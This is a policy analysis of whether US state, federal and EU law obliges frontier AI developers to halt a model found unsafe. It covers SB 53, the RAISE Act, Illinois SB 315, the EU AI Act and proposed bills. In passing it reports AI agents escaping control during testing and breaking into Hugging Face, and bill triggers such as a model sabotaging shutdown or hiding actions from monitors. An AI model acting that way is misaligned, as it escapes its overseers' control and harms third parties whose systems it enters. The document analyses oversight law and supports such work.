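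Prosecutors may find a cover-up easier to punish. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing an FTC investigation by concealing a data breach. He received three years' probation. An executive who hid the imagined developer's test results from the current FTC inquiry would run a similar risk. So far the Justice Department seems more interested in outsiders than in developers. The AI task force it announced in November is meant to stop foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American models, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*.

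### Can lawsuits do the work of a duty to halt?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". The idea has some merit, because a manager who expects to lose a billion dollars in court has a reason to wait, and no official has to write a technical standard that soon goes out of date. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout likewise thinks existing law matters more than the companies admit. She accuses them of announcing plans for "illegally dangerous products" while asking for special treatment.

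But "guarantee" is much too strong. Garcia's son died in February 2024, she sued that October, and the case settled without a trial in January 2026, nearly two years after his death. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times in that period. The expectation of a lawsuit can change a developer's behavior sooner than the lawsuit itself, but only if managers think the victim will be able to prove her case. An attacker who uses a model to break into a bank, for example, is unlikely to reveal which model it was, and that could make the bank's case hard to prove.

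Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible disaster gets bigger, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. That would cover almost any verdict in American history, but only 13 percent of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. If a company chose to run a small risk of such a catastrophe and it happened, other people would bear most of the loss.

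The threat of a lawsuit may also discourage companies from recording what they find. If a test report could help a plaintiff win punitive damages after an accident, a cautious lawyer may tell engineers to report by telephone or run fewer tests. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally cannot use a later repair to prove that the company was negligent, but that protection does not cover a candid report written before the launch. Companies also have reasons to test and keep records. A jury may consider a developer careless simply for avoiding tests, and destroying records can be a crime, though findings that were never written down are hard to subpoena.

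Changing the standard of liability would help with this. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a similar model law for catastrophic harm. A developer would then have to compensate anyone harmed whether or not it had written anything down, so it would have less to lose by testing thoroughly. Testing could still increase what it owed if punitive damages depended on what its managers knew. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is milder. It would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities, so a trial would still focus mainly on what the managers knew.

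Another option, which Haykel (2025) considers in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, is to give companies immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. That would make it safer for them to record bad findings. But if the immunity covered the imagined developer, it could disclose its test results, pass its audit and launch the model, and the patient would have nobody to sue.

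## Do state or European laws require a halt?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, but none expressly forbids a developer from releasing a model it has found unsafe. The laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company whose framework requires it to stop may have a legal duty to do so. The European Union goes further. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to make a developer withdraw a model from the European market and to fine one that refuses.

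| Part of a duty to halt | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Whatever the developer's framework sets | The same | The same, from 2028 | A serious risk at EU level; developers set their own thresholds first |
| Required act | Follow the framework and report | The same, plus a filing with the state | The same, plus a yearly audit | Assess and reduce the risk; withdraw the model if the Commission requires it |
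| Someone able to verify | The attorney general, by investigating | A state office and the attorney general | An independent auditor, from 2028 | The Commission, which can test the model |
| Someone able to order the act | Nobody under SB 53; perhaps a court under an older law | No official named for this | Apparently nobody | The Commission |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

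### California makes the framework binding

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, but it counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. It imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

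Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. A company that ignored its framework used to risk embarrassment, but in California it can now be sued.

The state doesn't set the thresholds or specify what the company must do when a model crosses one. A framework would cover the required subjects whether it let executives decide after weighing the results or required them to cancel the launch.

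SB 53 also focuses on very large disasters. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The imagined developer's model could cause the last two kinds of incident. But the developer's managers might conclude that the model would never cause harm on that scale, and then the framework need not address it at all.

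### What the company must report in California

A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the day it deploys a new model. It may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years. The imagined developer could therefore launch on time if it published the summary, including the unfavorable results, by then.

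SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The office must keep these summaries confidential, and the law gives it no power to act on them except by passing on incident reports.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The imagined hospital break-in would probably count, because the definition includes a loss of control that causes bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in might not, because nobody is known to have been hurt and no public estimate puts the damage near a billion dollars. The only other category that might fit covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls,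 in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI's agents did that.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation, to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and must report those concerns to directors every quarter. The whistleblower protections may be the most useful part of SB 53 in the imagined case, because someone on the testing team could tell the attorney general about the results with ten days to spare.

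### What if the framework says "stop"?

Suppose the imagined developer's framework bars it from releasing any model that goes outside its authorized limits in more than 1 percent of tests, until engineers have fixed the fault. The model does so in 6 percent of tests. If the company releases it anyway without fixing the fault, the company has failed to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can sue.

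The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group and negligible for the largest. The law doesn't define how to count violations, so a prosecutor might argue that each day the model stays on the market is a new violation. It also doesn't authorize the attorney general to seek an order stopping the release. It mentions injunctions only for employees whose employers have retaliated against them.

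An older state law, California's Unfair Competition Law, may allow a court to order a halt. It lets the attorney general ask a judge to stop an unlawful business practice, including one that violates another statute, and SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. A judge could therefore order the company to keep a promise in its framework, including a promise to hold back the model. The company would reply that legislators chose a fine as the remedy. No court has decided the point, but the state seems to have the better argument, since it would only be asking the company to follow a rule the company wrote.

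The company can avoid this rule by rewriting it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but SB 53 does not require the justification to be a good one. The imagined developer could raise its limit from 1 percent to 10 percent today, launch in ten days, and publish the new limit and its justification 20 days after that. The attorney general could sensibly argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another one, but SB 53 does not expressly require this.

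A company can also leave its strongest promises out of the compliance framework that binds it. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. When it removed its pledge to pause from that policy two months later, there was no obvious violation to sue over.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for hacking, a level none of its earlier models had reached. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had deployed the model without the extra safeguards its framework required at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

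OpenAI disputed this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report published with the model, which said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods). OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

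Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, because a company that thinks its safety rule is unclear should clarify it before applying it to a product. If the explanation in the safety report in fact changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish the changed framework with a justification. But companies do write unclear sentences by accident, and OpenAI was open about how it read this one.

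SB 53 would excuse a false statement by OpenAI if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the law has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. A court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant.

As far as is known, no court has been asked to rule on the alleged violation. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. SB 53 requires little more than a plan of the company's own choosing and honesty about it, which is why Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing". The dispute suggests that companies have a reason to write vaguer plans, because a clear rule is easier to break.

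### California sues over Hugging Face

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used older laws for his largest case so far. His office had been building AI expertise since early 2026, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In September it opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and around the start of October it subpoenaed OpenAI. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he claims that developers must prevent cyberattacks by their models "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service".

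California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety and by letting agents enter other people's systems. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe training and testing are a public nuisance, which is a harm to a considerable number of people that a court can order someone to end.

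Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Neither claim is for SB 53's $1 million penalty. OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 of those losses each counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The state could also count misleading statements as violations, and it wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

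The request for an injunction matters much more. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Nuisance law, which has been in California's Civil Code since 1872, is more useful here than SB 53 because it covers training and testing, and because a judge can act on it without finding that the company broke its own framework. The judge could order OpenAI to stop certain tests until it had secured them.

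To grant an order, the judge would have to decide that the danger to outsiders outweighs the social value of the testing, and then write the order precisely enough for engineers to follow. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The problem is that widespread, and pointing this out may win OpenAI some sympathy, but it is a weak defense to a claim about the company's own agents. No court has yet ruled on any of these questions.

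### The bans that two governors removed

Legislators in two states have passed bills that come much closer to requiring a halt. California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden a developer to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or help cause critical harm, and would have let the attorney general seek an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats SB 53 as a milder successor to SB 1047.

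In 2025, New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The original act prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act also required developers to put safeguards in place before deployment, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

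New York has since removed the ban from its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment repeals the whole 2025 article and replaces it with one that omits the ban. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the ban will never apply to anyone.

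Developers had a fair complaint about the removed wording. "Unreasonable risk" is hard to judge before a launch, and a company that guessed wrong could face a lawsuit over a model that had harmed nobody. But courts routinely decide what is reasonable in negligence cases, and the company would at least have had to consider whether its model's risk was unreasonable.

What remains of New York's RAISE Act is close to California's SB 53, with a few improvements. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, even if it has not reached a conclusion. That wording would cover a company that saw its agents escaping but classified the escapes as ordinary security faults. A second violation can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the state's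 Department of Financial Services will run the system and can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The new text contains one ban. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs. The ban covers internal use as well as release, but the statement mainly requires the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer whose filings and payments are up to date can proceed even after an alarming test result.

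### Illinois brings in auditors

Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits from an early version of SB 53. The audits would have started in 2030, but legislators dropped them to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's amendment removed independent audits too.

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements, which matter most for a halt, start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate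 Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law and that the maximum fines are the same as New York's.

Under SB 53, California has to rely on whistleblowers, watchdogs and its own investigators to discover that a company has broken its framework. An audit addresses this weakness, because an auditor who reads the test results and the minutes of the launch meeting can see whether managers followed their own rule. But the audit happens only once a year, so if the imagined developer broke its framework in April and the auditor arrived in December, the model would have been on sale for eight months. The auditor would also have nothing to report if the framework never required a halt.

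Two California bills from the 2025–26 session also concern outside checks. As introduced, AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors and let the public report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have a defense in injury lawsuits. A certifier could refuse an unsafe model, but certification would be voluntary, so the developer would lose that defense but could still release the model.

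CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported in October that Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards. The article did not name the bills, so it is unclear whether these were the two. Newsom had also signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents.

### Can the federal government displace the state laws?

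Congress could preempt all these state laws, meaning override them with a federal statute. In 2025, the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then failed to get a similar measure into the annual defense bill.

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order works only if the lawsuits succeed or the states give in. California's attorney general counts three federal attempts to prevent state regulation and has opposed each one.

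As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law displacing SB 53, RAISE or SB 315, and no court is known to have struck down any of them. In October, Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) found that there was still no single, comprehensive federal law on AI.

The main argument for preemption, that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules, has some force for AI laws in general but is much weaker for frontier models. Slaughter and May count more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 states. But Davis Wright Tremaine describe the three states' frontier model laws as "substantially harmonized" and a national standard in practice, because developers offer their best models everywhere. Bonta doubts that Congress would replace state laws with its own rules if it preempted them, given how long it has been stuck on data protection.

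SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Suppose a developer's framework required it to suspend a model that the Pentagon had bought on terms requiring uninterrupted service. The contract would take precedence, and SB 53 would no longer bind the developer to suspend the model for the Pentagon, the customer most likely to use it in a weapon.

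The other provision lets California accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting in place of its own rules, if it is at least as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard and then breaks it violates California law. So if the Super Intelligence Force published a strict enough reporting guide, California could make it legally binding on developers that chose to follow it, even though federal law did not.

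### What Europe asks of developers

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classifies the most capable general-purpose models as "models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this category if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The cluster that would need 29 days to reach 10^26 operations would pass the EU threshold in about three days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

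Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay; and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

A duty to reduce a risk can amount to a duty to wait, if waiting is the only way to reduce it. The imagined developer could hardly claim to have reduced the risk if it launched a model that it knew would break into other people's computers. But Article 55 doesn't say how far a company must reduce a risk before releasing a model, so developers turn to a voluntary document for that.

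### The European promise not to proceed

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show how they meet the Act's requirements. Its safety chapter contains the clearest stop rule in any of these documents. Under Measure 4.2, signatories will develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, signatories must first hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, then add safeguards and assess the risks again.

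The Code covers both parts of the imagined developer's finding, because it requires every signatory to assess the risks of hacking and loss of control. It also covers internal use and dangers that are still approaching, so a company can't train a model right up to its threshold and then claim it didn't foresee the danger.

The developer still decides what "acceptable" means, but it has to set measurable levels of risk in advance, justify them, leave a margin for error and show them to the Commission's AI Office. These requirements make it harder than in California for a company to choose a definition that suits it. The developer must also give the AI Office a full report on each model by the time it goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later in some cases, so officials who disagree with the company's judgement may not learn of it until launch day.

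OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the stop rule, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it can try to show that it does so by other adequate means. A signatory that ignored Measure 4.2 would not automatically be breaking the law, but it would already have told the Commission in writing what it thought the law required.

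### The Commission's power to withdraw a model

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and require access, including to source code. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to comply with the Act, add safeguards, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

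A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out one of these requests, as the Act calls them, can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. The same maximum applies to refusing access or supplying misleading information. A company can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force during the challenge unless a judge suspends it.

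Once the Commission has used it, this power has all five parts of a duty to halt, and no other power in these laws does. Until then, the developer must reduce the risk but has no express duty to stop.

### In what order must the Commission act?

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would normally start by asking the company for information. If the answers didn't show whether the company had complied, the office could evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also go straight to an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, especially if the Act's panel of independent scientists has sent it a formal warning. At several points it can choose to open a "structured dialogue" with the company.

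The Commission can require new safeguards only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal has no such condition and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the Commission could take a model off the market on less evidence than it needs to require a better filter. But EU courts insist on proportionate measures, so a cautious Commission would probably do the evaluation anyway.

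The Act also gives the developer a right to reply, borrowed from the EU's general law on product safety checks, which gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against it. A ten-day countdown to launch contains at most eight working days. So even if the Commission learned of the imagined developer's results at once and skipped every other step, the ordinary procedure would finish after the model was on sale. The Commission would almost certainly need the exception for urgent cases involving health, safety or other public interests, which allows it to act first and hear the company afterwards.

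Without that exception, the process could take months. If the AI Office allowed four weeks for answers, spent eight weeks testing the model and gave the company the minimum two weeks to reply, the request to withdraw would arrive 14 weeks after the first letter. A fine for ignoring the request would need separate findings and another hearing.

The Commission has acted both slowly and quickly under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It opened a case against X in December 2023 and did not fine the company until December 2025. But when it threatened in April 2024 to suspend a TikTok feature that paid people to watch videos, TikTok withdrew the feature in Europe within two days. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission impose interim measures while it investigates. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models contain no equivalent, so the Commission would have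 to rely on the urgency exception instead.

### What Europe has done so far

The Commission's early steps were mild. It published guidelines alongside the Code, and for the first year it treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. As of early December 2026, four months after it gained its enforcement powers, it is not publicly known to have fined a developer of a general-purpose model or required one to withdraw a model, though it may have sent unannounced requests for information.

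The Commission has limited power over models still in development, because the AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Developers must still reduce systemic risks that come from development, so the Commission could argue that the Act covers how companies train models they intend to sell in Europe. But the Act probably would not cover a model that a San Francisco company built and ran only for its own engineers. OpenAI was testing its agents internally when they broke into Hugging Face, and one of the models behind them had never been released.

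A withdrawal would also apply only to the European market. The hypothetical developer could release the model in the United States on the planned day without launching it in Europe, and there would then be nothing to withdraw from the European market.

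## How could a duty to halt be written?

Makers of cars and household products already have a legal duty to act when they discover a dangerous defect. Congress passed the vehicle safety law in 1966 and the consumer product law in 1972, so anyone writing a similar duty for AI developers can learn from half a century of experience.

### What a carmaker must do

Once a carmaker determines that a vehicle has a safety defect, it has five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the company send an incomplete report and add the missing details as they become available. The limit was already five working days in 1971, when NHTSA replied to a request from the truck maker International Harvester for 15 days instead (Carter, 1971, *FMVSR INTERPRETATION*).

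The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification pursuant to a manufacturer's decision* also requires the company to notify the vehicle's owners, normally within 60 days after its report. The company must repair or replace the vehicle for free or refund the owner. Dealers may not sell a new vehicle with the defect until it is fixed, so the finding halts sales. If a company refuses to recall a vehicle, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. At 2025 rates, the maximum fine was about $28,000 per violation and $139 million for a related series of violations.

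The weak point in this law is that the duty begins when a carmaker "determines" that a defect exists. General Motors began recalling cars with faulty ignition switches in February 2014, about a decade after its engineers learned that the switch could slip and cut the engine. Staff had treated the stalling as a matter of customer convenience, although a slipped switch also disabled the airbags. The company's compensation fund later linked the fault to 124 deaths. GM paid a $35 million fine, then the maximum, for reporting late. A federal court had ruled in 1983 that a carmaker has the same duty if it *should* have determined that a defect existed, but regulators can use that rule only once they know what the engineers knew.

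### A better trigger for household products

The Consumer Product Safety Act can require a company to report a product before the company has decided whether it is unsafe. The duty begins when the company has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The company must then report immediately, which the regulations define as within 24 hours. If it is unsure, it can normally take up to ten working days to investigate. It does not have to admit in the report that the product is defective.

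The maximum fine is $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series, and a willful violation can lead to prison. By the time Peloton reported a problem with one of its treadmill models to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, it had more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects being pulled under the machine, including a child who died. In 2023 it agreed to pay $19 million for reporting late and for distributing recalled treadmills. Later that year, a jury convicted two executives at the appliance company Gree USA of failing to report dehumidifiers that caught fire.

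A report does not stop sales by itself. The Commission can order a company to stop selling a product after a hearing, or seek faster action from a court if the hazard is imminent. To encourage companies to stop voluntarily, the Commission's staff will not make a preliminary finding that a product is hazardous if the company reports the problem, stops selling the product and starts a recall within 20 working days.

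The carmakers' rule would let the imagined developer's managers debate whether the model was really defective until after the launch. Under the product rule, they might have to report within a day of receiving such clear results, with nine days left before the launch.

### Where an AI model differs from a car

A rule for AI developers would have to cover internal use as well as sales, because a model can do damage during training, whereas a car with bad brakes harms nobody while it sits in the factory.

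Deciding what counts as a defect is also harder for a model than for a car. Many customers want a model that can find security flaws, whereas no driver wants an ignition switch that cuts the engine. Criminal misuse is one of the main dangers of frontier models, but the law doesn't treat a fast car as defective just because a criminal could use it to escape. The comparison works better for the imagined model's other fault, going outside its limits, because a model that does this has failed to do what its user asked.

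A carmaker that finds a faulty switch usually knows how to make a good one, but a developer may know that its model misbehaves without knowing why. Repairing the model could take months of retraining and still fail. Closed models are much easier to recall than cars, though. Many owners never bring in a recalled car, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable for everyone in one evening. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a duty to halt has to apply before its release.

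Notifying customers would not be enough either. The imagined hospital patient had never bought or used the model that injured her.

### Why a developer might prefer not to look

A duty to act on bad findings gives a company a reason not to look for them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) analyzes this problem for disclosure duties. If a company already knows about a risk, requiring it to tell consumers is useful. But companies gather more information when disclosure is voluntary, because they can use good results to sell the product and withhold bad ones. Consumers can't assume that a silent company is hiding a bad result, because it may not have run any tests. Voluntary disclosure could leave society better off if it leads to enough extra testing.

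A duty to halt makes the problem worse, because a bad result then costs the company its launch date as well as some customers.

Liability can change this if a company must pay for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect. The company gains nothing by hiding a risk, since it will have to pay for the harm anyway. If it pays only when it has been careless, the same problem remains.

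### An example with numbers

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. A test that always finds the flaw costs $2 million, and the delay needed to fix it costs $40 million. A flawed model does $150 million of harm if the developer releases it. The developer pays $30 million of that, and other people bear the rest.

| What the developer does | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to everyone |
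|---|---|---|
| Releases the model without testing | $6 million | $30 million |
| Tests it and releases it whatever the result | $8 million | $32 million |
| Tests it and fixes any flaw | $10 million | $10 million |

The developer's cheapest choice is to release the model without testing, which costs an average of $6 million (20 percent of $30 million). Testing the model and fixing any flaw costs an average of $10 million ($2 million plus 20 percent of $40 million). A duty to halt has no effect, because it rules out only the option in the middle row of the table, which the developer wouldn't have chosen anyway. Free government testing wouldn't be enough either, because the developer would still expect to lose $8 million to delays, more than the $6 million it expects to lose by not testing.

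Congress could solve this by requiring the test as well as the halt, which leaves the developer with only the bottom row. Alternatively, Congress could make the developer pay for all of the harm. Releasing the model untested would then cost $30 million on average, so the developer would test and fix it even without a duty to halt.

Compulsory testing without a duty to halt gives the worst outcome in the table. The developer runs the test, finds the flaw and releases the model anyway, because the $30 million in damages is less than the $40 million cost of a delay. Publishing the test result might drive away enough customers to change that decision, but a confidential report to an agency would not.

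A law that made testing compulsory would need a penalty for skipping it. In this example, a fine of more than $4 million would be enough if regulators caught every developer that skipped the test. If they caught one in four, the fine would have to exceed $16 million.

Developers test their models, partly because customers want to know what a model can do. They are more likely to test too gently than to skip testing. A statute can require a company to spend a month checking whether its model gives advice on biological weapons, but it can hardly motivate the testers to find it. This is a good reason to use outside testers whose pay doesn't depend on the model's launch.

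### What the summer's proposals would do

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026. Its most important requirements are tests for severe risks, comparable public reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate", according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The gate presumably restricts which models federal agencies can buy, so a developer whose model failed could still sell it to everyone else. None of the four would by itself stop a public release. The Institute objected that all four rely on methods that do not yet exist.

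The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, comes much closer to a duty to halt. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The department would check that the company had obeyed. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

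The bill has all five parts of a duty to halt, but its trigger would not apply before the imagined developer launches its model. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the developer's alarming results came from tests. The bill also covers only systems that a company already offers to others. The company must also have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous year. Read literally, this condition could exclude any new model, though the department could change the definition by rule. Once the model was on sale and had broken into the hospital, the department could probably order a shutdown.

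Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill might not have applied to that attack, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Exempting tests is sensible as long as the model stays inside the test environment, because without an exemption developers would avoid testing for dangerous behavior. Congress could keep the exemption but end it as soon as a model reaches a system outside the test.

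The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would write much of California's approach into federal law. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, large developers would have to follow their own safety frameworks, covering both internal use and release. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The summary lists no official who could stop a release directly, but federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction, so a judge could enforce a developer's own rule against releasing a model.

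The draft also goes further than California by requiring an independent body, licensed by CAISI, to check whether the framework is *adequate*. If the imagined developer raised its limit for unauthorized behavior from 1 percent to 10 percent a few days before launch, this body could object. But the body would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model it had audited, so it would risk less by being too lenient.

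According to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft in July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and transparency reports.

### Stronger bills since the summer

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

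Anthropic has sent Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Commerce would have to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control could foreseeably soon cause a disaster on the scale set in California's SB 53, with over 50 people killed or badly hurt or damage above $1 billion. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, which would leave a week to go to a judge before the imagined launch. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, since it would have prevented Commerce from taking Fable offline with a letter. But the threshold may be too high. None of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 did that much harm, and a judge might doubt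 that the next one would.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and three stronger proposals followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a new regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. It relies on independent organizations to test models, as does Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which would not set binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not signed on to the revision.

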